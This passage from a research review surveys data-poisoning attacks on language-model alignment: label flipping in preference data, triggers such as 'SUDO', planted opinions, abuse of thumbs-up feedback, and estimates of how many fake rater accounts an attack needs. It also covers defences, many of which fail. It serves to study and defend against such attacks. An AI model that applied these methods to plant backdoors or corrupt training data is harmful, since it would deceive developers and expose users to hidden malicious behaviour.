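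The guarantee depends on how varied the data are. If the comparisons cover every relevant feature of the replies well, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by an amount roughly proportional to ε. Under weaker conditions, the shortfall grows with the square root or even the fourth root of ε. For ε = 0.002, the square root is about 0.045 and the fourth root about 0.21, before multiplying by other factors. The proofs also require every reward to be a weighted sum of known features, which is far simpler than a real reward model. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and left language models to future work.

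Because ε depends on how many comparisons are corrupted, not on how many people submit them, 200 flipped labels do the same damage whether they come from one account or 200. This is an advantage over methods that have to judge each rater. But extra accounts let an attacker submit more data, so the developer still needs some limit on accounts to know what ε is.

The guarantee is much weaker against an attack on one subject. In the earlier case, 300 of 100,000 comparisons are about one dangerous subject, and 200 of those are flipped. The method discards the 200 comparisons that fit worst. If nothing else in the data bears on the subject, the best fit comes from discarding the 100 honest comparisons and 100 unusual ones from elsewhere, which leaves all the false labels in place. The theorem for well-covered data requires coverage of at least 5ε, or 0.01, in every direction. If the two replies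 differ by 1 on the relevant feature in those 300 pairs and not at all in the rest, coverage is only 0.003, so the theorem doesn't apply.

This protection disadvantages honest raters even when nobody attacks, because the comparisons that fit worst include sincere minority opinions. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) takes a related approach to DPO. One version removes the K comparisons whose reversal would have the largest effect on training, and another keeps them at a reduced weight. Both versions target the influence a flipped label can have on training, but honest comparisons on a rare subject may also be among the most influential, so the developer would lose some of that evidence.

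### Labellers who want a different model

A labeller may also lie to make the model reflect their own preferences. In an example adapted from Kleine Buening and colleagues, one labeller values only caution and another only detail. Reply A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while reply B scores 0.75 on caution and zero on detail. If both labellers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer trains the model to prefer A. But if the cautious labeller pretends to dislike detail as strongly as they like caution, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the developer trains the model to prefer B. The lie raises that labeller's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75.

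The median method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose makes such exaggeration much less useful. It allows a margin of error around each labeller's estimated preferences and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable median within those margins. If k labellers each judge n pairs and there are d features, then up to logarithmic factors,

- a labeller gains at most about κ√(d/n) by lying, and
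- the model falls short of the best one by about √(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n).

Here κ and κ* measure how poorly the labellers' pairs cover the relevant features. The second line has an extra factor of k because of the protection. This factor remains even if all k labellers are honest and want exactly the same thing, because the method doesn't pool their labels. If the number of labellers doubles, each must judge four times as many pairs to keep that term constant, so the developer has to buy eight times as many labels.

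These bounds avoid the worst-case limit of 1/k by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. This assumption is doubtful in safety training, because a model that refuses dangerous requests at a higher rate often refuses harmless ones at a higher rate too.

The protection also does not cover extra accounts, which can shift the median even if their owner enters true preferences in every one. The same problem arises in auctions. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) notes that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction gives bidders no reason to lie about what they would pay, but bidders can still manipulate it by using false names.

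*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts each worker's influence over time, aiming for honest workers to gain more long-term influence or pay than liars. This gives workers a reason to protect their account's record, but a worker whose influence has collapsed can regain it by opening a new account, unless new accounts start with very little.

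Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask how to combine people's reported preferences, setting aside the problem of noisy labels. They prove that two kinds of rule give nobody a reason to lie and still follow the group when it is unanimous. One takes a separate vote on each choice the model will face. The other, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. The developer doesn't have to hold a lottery, because a single model can give everyone the same expected benefit as the lottery would.

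Random dictatorship loses some of the value of compromise. In the example of caution and detail, it would choose A and B half the time each, for an average total value of 0.875 instead of 1. Each account is also equally likely to be the dictator, so a second account doubles its owner's influence. An attacker with less than half of the accounts therefore wins more often than under a majority vote among three random raters, and one with more than half wins less often.

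## Experiments that corrupt preference labels

Researchers have measured how much false preference data it takes to change a model. They corrupt part of a public dataset, train a model on it, and compare the result with a model trained on clean data. The share needed in these experiments ranges from 0.3% to about half. Much of the difference comes from the attacker's aim, because raising the scores of a few chosen replies takes far fewer false labels than making a model harmful on every subject. The share also depends on whether the attacker can only choose between replies, can write text as well, or controls the training software.

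The researchers edited the data themselves instead of recruiting dishonest raters, so their results show the effects of false labels in a dataset, but not how easily an attacker could get them there.

### Flipping labels on existing pairs

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider arguably the most realistic threat to preference data, a dishonest rater who can change only the labels.

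The 0.3% figure comes from Wu and colleagues, whose attacker tries to make the reward model score chosen replies above others. They trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on a public set of 30,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness. In the most extreme case, the attacker flipped 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, and succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

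In one simple version of the attack, the attacker flips the labels on the pairs whose losing reply most resembles the target. The reward model learns to score those replies highly, and the target's score rises with them. This often worked as well as choosing labels by calculating their effect on training, and sometimes much better.

Wu and colleagues ran the language-model test only once because of the computing it required. In their tests on robot control and product recommendations, success varied widely, and many of the attacks that worked needed between 1% and 10% of the labels. An attack counts as successful if the target replies merely outscore others, which an average reply would do about half the time without any attack. Wu and colleagues report a significant effect on language models trained with the corrupted reward model, but overrating a few replies is a much narrower fault than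 general harmfulness.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead tried to make a model give longer answers, which cost customers more when a company charges by length. Their attack selects preference pairs in three steps.

1. It keeps only pairs in which the preferred reply is the shorter one.
2. It drops pairs in which one reply is clearly safer, because flipping those would make the model noticeably more harmful and might expose the attack.
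3. It flips the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length.

Researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a public set of 330,000 comparisons, about 16,500 labels, and ran the full RLHF process on LLaMA-7B. For comparison, they also flipped 5% at random from the pairs that passed the first filtering step.

| Labels used in training | Average answer length, in tokens | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
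|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped after the first step only | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped after all three steps | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

Careful selection lengthened the answers more and did less damage to safety. The 57.1% figure is hard to interpret because two models trained on clean data would also differ in length from prompt to prompt. When Wang and colleagues tried to lengthen only the answers to questions containing "How", the model trained on randomly flipped labels gave longer answers than the clean model for 45.9% of those questions and 37.6% of the rest, so the measure can evidently change a lot for reasons unrelated to the attacker's aim. Careful selection had no clear advantage when the attacker flipped only 1% of the labels.

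A stylistic habit seems easy to plant in a model. In another test, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour replies with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

Making a model harmful in general is much harder for an attacker who can only flip labels. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* on Mistral 7B, using a public Anthropic dataset of 42,537 harmlessness comparisons. Flipping a quarter of the labels, chosen for their effect on training, did about as much damage as flipping half at random. They call even a quarter impractical. It is more than 80 times the share in Wu and colleagues' most extreme case, where the attacker could also change only labels.

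### Writing prompts and replies

A rater who also writes the prompts can plant a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used the same Anthropic dataset, in which the person who wrote each prompt also chose between the replies. They added "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and swapped the labels so that the harmful reply was marked as better.

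In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on clean data preferred the safe reply in 73.3% of test pairs that contained the trigger. That figure fell to 42.5% when they corrupted 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, and to 28.2% when they corrupted 5%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed between 73% and 75%, so a developer's ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was about as vulnerable.

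The finished chatbot was harder to corrupt. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning only when at least 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100) were false, except that 3% was enough if training ran twice over the prompts or if all the false comparisons were about murder. The murder version worked well on prompts about murder but did not extend far to other harmful subjects.

The damage can fade at this stage because the attacker no longer supplies the replies. The chatbot writes its own, and it learns the backdoor only if it happens to give a harmful reply to a prompt with the trigger and the reward model scores that reply highly. If it gives a harmful reply to 2% of such prompts, one pass over the data would produce about four rewarded examples at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and about 43 at 5%. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also limits how far the chatbot can change.

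Rando and Tramèr conclude that the percentage of prompts with the trigger matters more than the total number. Two passes at 3% showed the chatbot about 2,550 such prompts, more than the 2,130 in one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer reuses the raters' prompts for reinforcement learning. With other prompts, the trigger might never appear at that stage.

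Later training can also increase the damage. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons that favoured replies praising or criticising a target such as Coca Cola or refugees. They added 3,500 to a set of 349,000 comparisons built from Reddit votes (a 1% increase) and 2,000 to a set of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic (a 4.6% increase). The attack used no trigger, so the planted opinion could appear in answer to any prompt.

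On the Anthropic data, the corrupted reward model scored a planted positive reply above the original best reply 95.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for a clean reward model. For negative replies, the figures were 80.4% and 13.9%. Baumgärtner and colleagues then generated 32 replies to each prompt with the 11-billion-parameter language model, used the reward model to select the best, and trained the language model on those. They repeated this three times.

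A simple calculation explains why repetition helps the attacker. If one reply in 20 contains the planted opinion, the chance that at least one of 32 does is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%.

If the reward model always ranked such a reply first, 81% of the next round's training examples would contain the opinion. If only one reply in 1,000 contained it, about 3% of the examples would. Consistent with this, every attack succeeded when the language model expressed the planted opinion in more than 5.3% of its replies before the first round.

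Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of answers expressing the planted opinion trended upward and reached at least 10%. Attacks succeeded in 18 of the 24 combinations of target, opinion and dataset. In ten of the 12 combinations with a positive opinion, the model ended up expressing it in answer to at least 95% of test prompts. A developer would quickly notice a model that praised Coca Cola in reply to almost anything. Negative opinions were harder to plant, perhaps because a reward model that scores a negative reply above one alternative may still score it below the best of 31 alternatives.

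These attacks had help from an earlier stage, in which the language model learned to imitate examples before reinforcement learning. The planted replies made up 5.1% of those examples on the Reddit data and 2.3% on the Anthropic data, so the 1% figure understates how much false data the model saw. Results from small injections also call for caution because *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds comparisons may need a large number of them to mislead this kind of training.

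### Tests across many models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, they corrupted 3% of Anthropic's preference comparisons by ending the prompt with the trigger "What do you think?" and having an AI model rewrite the preferred reply to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Averaged over the four subjects, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by 0.7 percentage points in the least affected model and by 81.9 in the most affected.

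Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. A small increase doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the attacker may have picked a poor trigger. The trigger "What do you think?" raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points, while "SUDO" raised them by 96.6. Phrases that don't fit the surrounding text generally made better triggers, but a reviewer would notice them more easily.

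Fu and colleagues fitted a curve to the frequency f of mentions at different poisoned shares r. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla it is

f = e^(143.37r − 7.41).

The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially alter a model, but its results suggest that an attacker gains almost nothing from very small amounts. The frequency was 0.06% with no poisoned data, 0.12% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, about 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplied the frequency by about four.

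In a second test, Fu and colleagues swapped the labels on 5% of another public dataset, UltraFeedback, and added the trigger to those prompts. The trigger lowered the models' helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but their honesty scores by no more than 12. An attacker's success therefore depends on which quality they attack as well as the amount of false data.

The effect can also extend beyond the exact trigger. Fu and colleagues planted unhelpful behaviour in comparisons marked with the year 2024 or 2025 and left those marked 2022 or 2023 clean. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness when the prompt gave a year up to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It also scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year appeared in its training comparisons, so a search for the planted phrases would not find every input that triggers the behaviour.

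A planted preference can weaken under DPO too. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained on comparisons of which 10% were poisoned to make the models express a negative view of AI when a prompt concerned it. The attack made such replies more common on new prompts, but less so than the models' ranking of the poisoned pairs would suggest. DPO compares two given replies, so it can make the planted one more likely than the other while the model remains unlikely to write either. The poisoned models still improved on a general test of preference training, which might reassure a developer who looked only at that score.

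### Controlling the training software

In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025), the attacker controls the software that a developer uses for RLHF. The developer supplies honest comparisons, and the software flips the labels on those that contain hate speech before training. This attacker needs no rater accounts, so identity checks and extra raters offer no protection. A dishonest labelling company, or an intruder who could edit its database, could change labels in the same way.

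Entezami and Naseh took a sample of 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's public data, a quarter of which contained hate speech. They reversed the labels on between a quarter and all of the hate-speech comparisons, or about 6% to 25% of the whole sample. With all of those labels reversed, one small reward model's accuracy on general test data fell from 65.7% to 59.1%, and another's fell from 66.7% to 63.4%. These drops were small for so many false labels because most labels were unchanged. On texts related to the targeted subject, the corrupted reward models generally gave higher scores than the clean ones.

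They then used the reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, an old language model, with between 117 and 762 million parameters. The clean reward model usually gave lower scores to replies from the corrupted versions, even when the software had flipped only a quarter of the targeted labels. But the size of the change followed no regular pattern, and the clean reward model is an unreliable measure, since it agreed with the human labels only about two thirds of the time. The experiment shows that the method can work on very small models, but it gives little idea of how well the method would work on a large one.

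### Why chosen pairs do more damage than random ones

Suppose that a reply's score is a weighted sum of features such as caution and length. For one comparison, let d be the features of the honestly preferred reply minus those of the other, and let p be the probability that the model already gives to the honest label. The honest label pulls the weights towards d with strength 1 − p, and a flipped label pushes them away with strength p. The flip therefore changes the pull on the weights by

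(1 − p)d − (−pd) = d.

In the threatening-letter case, the two strengths were 0.12 and 0.88, which add up to 1, as they would if the model had no preference. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses the same fact about a simple form of DPO. Since the change from flipping a label doesn't depend on what the model has learned, an attacker can add up the effects of many flips before training starts and look for a small set that pushes the model in the desired direction. With random flips, differences unrelated to the attacker's aim tend to cancel out.

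Kusaka and colleagues use a related property to reduce the number of false labels an attack needs. When the features are fixed, the trained weights depend on the labels only through one total per feature. If pairs of replies differ only in caution, flipping the label on one pair with a difference of 3 produces the same reward model as flipping the labels on three pairs with a difference of 1, so the attacker can replace three false labels with one. When there are many more comparisons than features, many sets of labels can give the same totals, and a standard optimisation program can search for the set with the fewest false labels.

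Applying this method to existing attacks significantly reduced the number of label flips. But the theory lets the attacker change the probability of a label by any fraction, whereas a real rater has to choose one reply or the other. The attacker must also see the whole dataset and know the features.

Pathmanathan and colleagues used a simpler method to choose pairs for a backdoor attack on DPO. They trained a model on clean data, found the comparisons it got right by the widest margin, and flipped their labels. In the weighted-sum model, these pairs differ most in the direction learned from the honest labels, so flipping them reverses that learning fastest. The next table gives GPT-4's average rating, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2 7B's replies to prompts with the trigger were after five passes over the data.

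| Share of comparisons corrupted | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Corrupting 0.5% of the data did about as much harm with chosen pairs as corrupting 4% did with random pairs. The random attack did less harm at 5% than at 4%, so differences of about half a point may be due to chance. The advantage of choosing pairs also took time to appear. After two passes, the ratings at 0.5% were 1.99 for random pairs and 2.09 for chosen ones.

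Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection with a separate reward model. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the chosen pairs damaged the reward model slightly less than random ones, but at 3% they damaged it more. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages of learning make it harder to attack efficiently.

### From a share of the data to a number of accounts

Percentages can make an attack seem either trivial or impossible, so the next table converts the shares from the experiments into numbers of accounts. It uses an invented dataset of 160,000 comparisons, 500 from each of 320 accounts, with one label per comparison, and assumes that every comparison from a false account serves the attack.

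| Share | Comparisons | Accounts | What that share did in an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 480 | 1 | Made target replies outscore others (Wu and colleagues) |
| 0.5% | 800 | 2 | Made a reward model fail when it met a trigger (Rando and Tramèr) |
| 1% | 1,600 | 4 | Planted opinions, with help from imitation training (Baumgärtner and colleagues) |
| 5% | 8,000 | 16 | Planted a backdoor that survived reinforcement learning (Rando and Tramèr) |
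| 25% | 40,000 | 80 | Made a model harmful without a trigger, using chosen pairs (Pathmanathan and colleagues) |
| 50% | 80,000 | 160 | Had about the same effect with random pairs (Pathmanathan and colleagues) |

Rando and Tramèr describe corrupting 5% of the labels as probably impractical, but one determined person could obtain the sixteen accounts needed. A seller asked AlgorithmWatch's reporters for $150 per account, and at that price sixteen would cost $2,400. Making the model harmful without a trigger would take 80 accounts, a quarter of the workforce.

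For an attacker who only labels, these account numbers are mostly too low, because such an attacker has to work with whatever pairs the platform supplies. Suppose that the attacker wants to flip m comparisons, all from the most useful fraction q of the dataset, and that each account labels L comparisons assigned at random. The number of accounts needed is then about

m / (qL).

The attacker needs two accounts to flip any 800 comparisons, or 16 if the comparisons must come from the most useful 10%. If they must be the best 800 in the whole dataset, as in Pathmanathan and colleagues' selection at 0.5%, q is 0.005 and the attacker needs all 320 accounts. Flipping pairs as they arrive would be more realistic, but a random attack in that experiment needed 4% to 5% of the data, which would take 13 to 16 accounts instead of two.

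The attacker must also know which pairs are useful. Wang and colleagues, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Kusaka and colleagues all let the attacker search the full dataset. A real rater sees only their own items, and much of the dataset may not exist yet when they start work. The best pairs also depend on the model. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests, the most influential pairs for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. Practising on a public model would therefore help only if it happened to resemble the developer's.

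Some aims require much less knowledge. A rater who wants to train the model to give longer answers can compare the length of two replies and choose the longer one whenever the difference in safety is small. Wang and colleagues found that their attack worked just as well when a publicly available classifier judged safety instead of the developer's own reward model. The attack still required searching the whole dataset for the largest differences in length, which a single rater can't do.

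An attacker who writes the prompts can make every submission useful, so the account numbers in the table are more realistic for a backdoor. But 800 prompts ending in the same strange word would be easy to spot, which is why Wang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks. A common phrase is harder to spot but may be a weaker trigger, as "What do you think?" was for Llama-3-8B.

Collecting several labels for each comparison considerably raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. If the developer collects three labels per comparison, assigns them at random and follows the majority, it needs 960 accounts that each label 500 items. If honest raters never choose the attacker's answer, the attacker needs about 40 of those accounts to decide 0.5% of the comparisons and about 130 to decide 5%. It would need fewer if honest raters sometimes chose its answer. The attacker couldn't choose which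 comparisons it decides, so an attack that depends on particular pairs would need more accounts.

### How commercial training differs

The largest model in PoisonBench has 32 billion parameters, and the models in the full RLHF experiments have at most 13 billion. Large commercial models may react differently, and these results don't show whether they would be more or less vulnerable. Rando and Tramèr found no effect of size between 7 and 13 billion parameters, while Fu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less in others.

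Commercial data may also differ from the public datasets. Raters often disagreed in Anthropic's harmlessness data, and Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists some false labels because it already has to work despite honest disagreement. A company with more consistent labels might spot false ones more easily, but training that relies on consistent labels might also give each false one more influence. The experiments mostly varied the share of false data within a dataset of fixed size, so they don't show whether an attacker would need ten times as many false comparisons to corrupt a dataset ten times larger.

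Most of the experiments trained models only once, on a finished dataset, whereas companies often collect comparisons in batches and show raters replies from newer versions of the model. Honest raters in a later batch could correct a model that had become too wordy or kept praising Coca-Cola, but they would be unlikely to correct a backdoor because they wouldn't type the trigger.

Simple filters did not reliably stop the attacks. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons that the model fitted worst. The share of prompts with longer answers fell from 73.1% to 65.3%, but harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, perhaps because the filter also discarded useful honest labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the worst-fitting 10% and missed most of the false comparisons. A model can learn a consistent trigger well enough that the false comparisons no longer fit badly. Removing the best-fitting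 10% caught about 60% of the false comparisons that the attacker had chosen for their effect, but it did not work well against those chosen at random. In Wu and colleagues' safety test, the attack remained nearly 100% effective after they applied several existing defences.

Changing the training method helped only a little. Fu and colleagues found that a version of DPO designed for noisy labels reduced the average damage from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Another method, IPO, reduced it to 22.7.

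Using separate sources of data looks more promising. Baumgärtner and colleagues took replies from a corrupted language model and had a clean reward model choose among them. The reward model rarely chose the planted opinion until most of the replies contained it. A developer could therefore limit this attack by training the reward model on data from a different group of contributors, as long as the attacker has no accounts in that group.

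Companies also know which account submitted each comparison, information that these filters did not use. The experiments scattered false labels through a dataset without assigning them to particular raters. In the invented dataset, 800 false comparisons are only 0.5% of the total, but if two accounts submitted them all, they would make up 80% of those accounts' work.

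## Experiments with planted examples and ordinary user feedback

Chatbot users can add to a company's training data without being hired as labellers, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down under a reply. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one such user could change what a model tells everyone else. The user could write prompts and vote, but couldn't write or edit the replies. The attack made a model more likely to accept false claims and to write insecure code, although false claims rarely appeared in its answers to open questions.

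### How votes can teach a model a false fact

The attacker first gets a false reply to vote for by asking the model to choose between two replies at random. In one prompt, the attacker told the model to flip a coin and say either that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle or that it isn't a recognised species. The attacker voted for the false answer whenever it appeared. The prompt also included "What is a wag?", which tied the false answer to a question other users might ask.

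A nearly even choice suits the attacker best. Suppose that the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker sees it in a share p of attempts. Each vote for it then changes the model with a strength of roughly 1 − p, because a model that already prefers an answer has little left to learn. The expected effect of one attempt is proportional to

p(1 − p),

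which is largest when p is 0.5. At 0.05 the effect is only about a fifth as large. With the coin prompt, two small open models gave the false answer 47% and 68% of the time.

Hillel and colleagues trained the language model Zephyr-7B on 2,000 feedback records. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and a public dataset stood in for the votes of ordinary users. The training method, KTO, makes replies with a thumbs up more probable and replies with a thumbs down less probable. A script assigned the votes, so no real users took part.

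| Attacker's aim | False option chosen before the attack | After the attack | Result on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a fictional animal | 5% | 65% | No effect with up to 2,000 false records |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No effect with up to 2,000 false records |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | 60% of programs were insecure |

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time, and the 53% for code is weak evidence by itself. The open coding test is much stronger evidence, because 60% of the programs turned off the check that a website is genuine. For the other two aims, the false claims appeared in open answers only in a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 records were false, and then in just 16% of those answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model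 already does than to replace what it knows.

The attack was also weaker under DPO, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. The paper describes these results as comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%.

### Would a real product use votes in this way?

Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI post about sycophancy, or excessive flattery, in GPT-4o as evidence that companies update their models with user feedback. Their experiments trained directly on each user's prompt, reply and vote, but they don't show that any company does this. A company might instead use the votes to train a reward model and then have the chatbot answer other prompts. The false claim would then have to appear again without the coin prompt. A similar obstacle weakened Rando and Tramèr's backdoor during reinforcement learning.

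A company could also filter the votes. It could easily find two hundred requests to choose between the same two sentences. Meta's researchers dropped users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions. That filter might remove someone who voted only for false claims, but it would probably miss an attacker who also cast several hundred honest votes.

The attack's success also depends on its subject. The ordinary feedback in the experiment had nothing to do with wags or website checks, so nobody contradicted the attacker. In a popular product, other users would vote on answers about the stock market, but few would ask about an animal that doesn't exist, so obscure subjects are probably the most vulnerable. In the financial test, 100 false records among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false option 73% of the time.

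An attacker who casts one vote a minute can cast 200 votes in less than three and a half hours. If the company counted only ten votes from each account, the same attack would take 20 accounts.

### Planting text in instruction data

Contributors who write example answers have more control than voters. In instruction tuning, a developer trains a model to imitate these answers. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could use about 100 planted examples to make T5, an older language model, treat words or phrases of the attacker's choice as negative.

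*PoisonForge* (2026) tested attacks on instruction tuning in 12 newer models. The attacker wanted the model to insert a name, year or location into its answers. Planted examples that mentioned a fixed detail five times succeeded 57.7% of the time, compared with 26.0% for those that mentioned it once.

In another version, the attacker wanted the model to mention any year at all. Ten planted examples contained seven different years, but the trained models used an average of 39, and 82% of the years in their answers had never appeared in the planted examples. A developer who searched the answers for the planted years would miss most of the effect.

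### A number instead of a percentage

The experiments on preference labels mostly measured the size of an attack as a share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share.

Their largest test concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in which a trigger came just before gibberish. One hundred such documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

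Their fine-tuning tests are closer to crowdsourced safety work. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples in which it complied after a trigger. The result closely fits

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of planted examples. By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The planted share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 examples to learn to switch to German after a trigger at least 80% of the time, again with datasets from 1,000 to 100,000.

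In the Llama test, Souly and colleagues matched every planted example with one honest refusal and enlarged the dataset only with harmless requests, so they didn't test whether thousands of extra refusals would weaken the attack. However, honest refusals don't contain the trigger, so they don't directly contradict the planted examples.

### What this means for fake accounts

A platform can make an attack harder by recruiting more honest people if the attack needs a fixed share of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of examples. The next table assumes that every account, honest or false, submits 50 items.

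| Honest accounts | False accounts needed to plant 250 items | False accounts needed to supply 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | about 10 |
| 10,000 | 5 | about 101 |
| 100,000 | 5 | about 1,010 |

Growth also makes the planted items harder to find. If reviewers read 1,000 random items, they will see about five of the 250 planted ones when there are 1,000 honest accounts, but they have only about a 5% chance of seeing any when there are 100,000. To keep the same chance of detection, the developer has to increase the number of items checked in proportion to the data.

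Spammers are different, because careless work mainly lowers general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when a share ε of their training text was corrupted. The damage roughly followed

Cε^a,

where C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model and how long it has trained. Because the damage depends on the share, adding honest data reduces it. A larger pool can therefore dilute the noise from a fixed group of spammers while giving little protection against a saboteur who plants a backdoor.

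### When honest examples help the attacker

Honest data can strengthen an attack. In one experiment from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the researchers planted 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird's name and received one not used since the 19th century. Models trained only on these examples answered Michael's other questions in a 19th-century manner at most 10% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for one model and 77.3% for another. The rate stayed low for users with other names.

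The planted examples alone don't show whether the old-fashioned answers go with the name Michael or with questions about birds. The honest examples rule out the bird questions, so the model learns to associate the style with the name. Clarke and colleagues describe the strength of the learned behaviour as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p is the number of planted examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The paper uses illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 planted examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated clean examples leaves it at 3%.

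A safety dataset contains many honest examples that resemble the planted ones, so it could produce this effect. Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in a test with examples of cheating on tasks. With the trigger prompt, the share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when clean examples replaced four fifths of the planted ones. But they used small models, and further clean data weakened the attack once planted examples became so rare that the average training batch contained less than one.

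### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and a later stage can remove what an attacker planted earlier. Souly and colleagues took the GPT-3.5 models that switched to German and trained them further on German questions with English answers. After 100 such examples, the backdoor worked less than 30% of the time. Similar training almost eliminated it in a smaller open model. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a real developer might not.

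*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a sequence closer to ordinary safety training. The researchers poisoned 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%), and the model then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. DPO on clean preference data disabled the backdoor. A saboteur who contributes only refusal examples may therefore fail, and has a better chance with accounts that also contribute preference data.

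Some backdoors survive later clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text to make models run an attacker's program on the user's computer, then gave the models three stages of clean training. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts that contained a certain kind of file path. Poisoned documents that described the rule linking the path to the command as a fact worked much better than sample conversations, which achieved only 3.2%.

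That attack took about 500,000 documents, far more than a few fake accounts could write by hand. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded, and Hu and colleagues ran this test only once. They cite Souly and colleagues as showing that backdoors survive later training, but the backdoors Souly and colleagues tested mostly did not. The finding that 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish is therefore a poor guide to how many an attacker would need for a more complicated behaviour in a finished product.

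### Harmless requests marked as harmful

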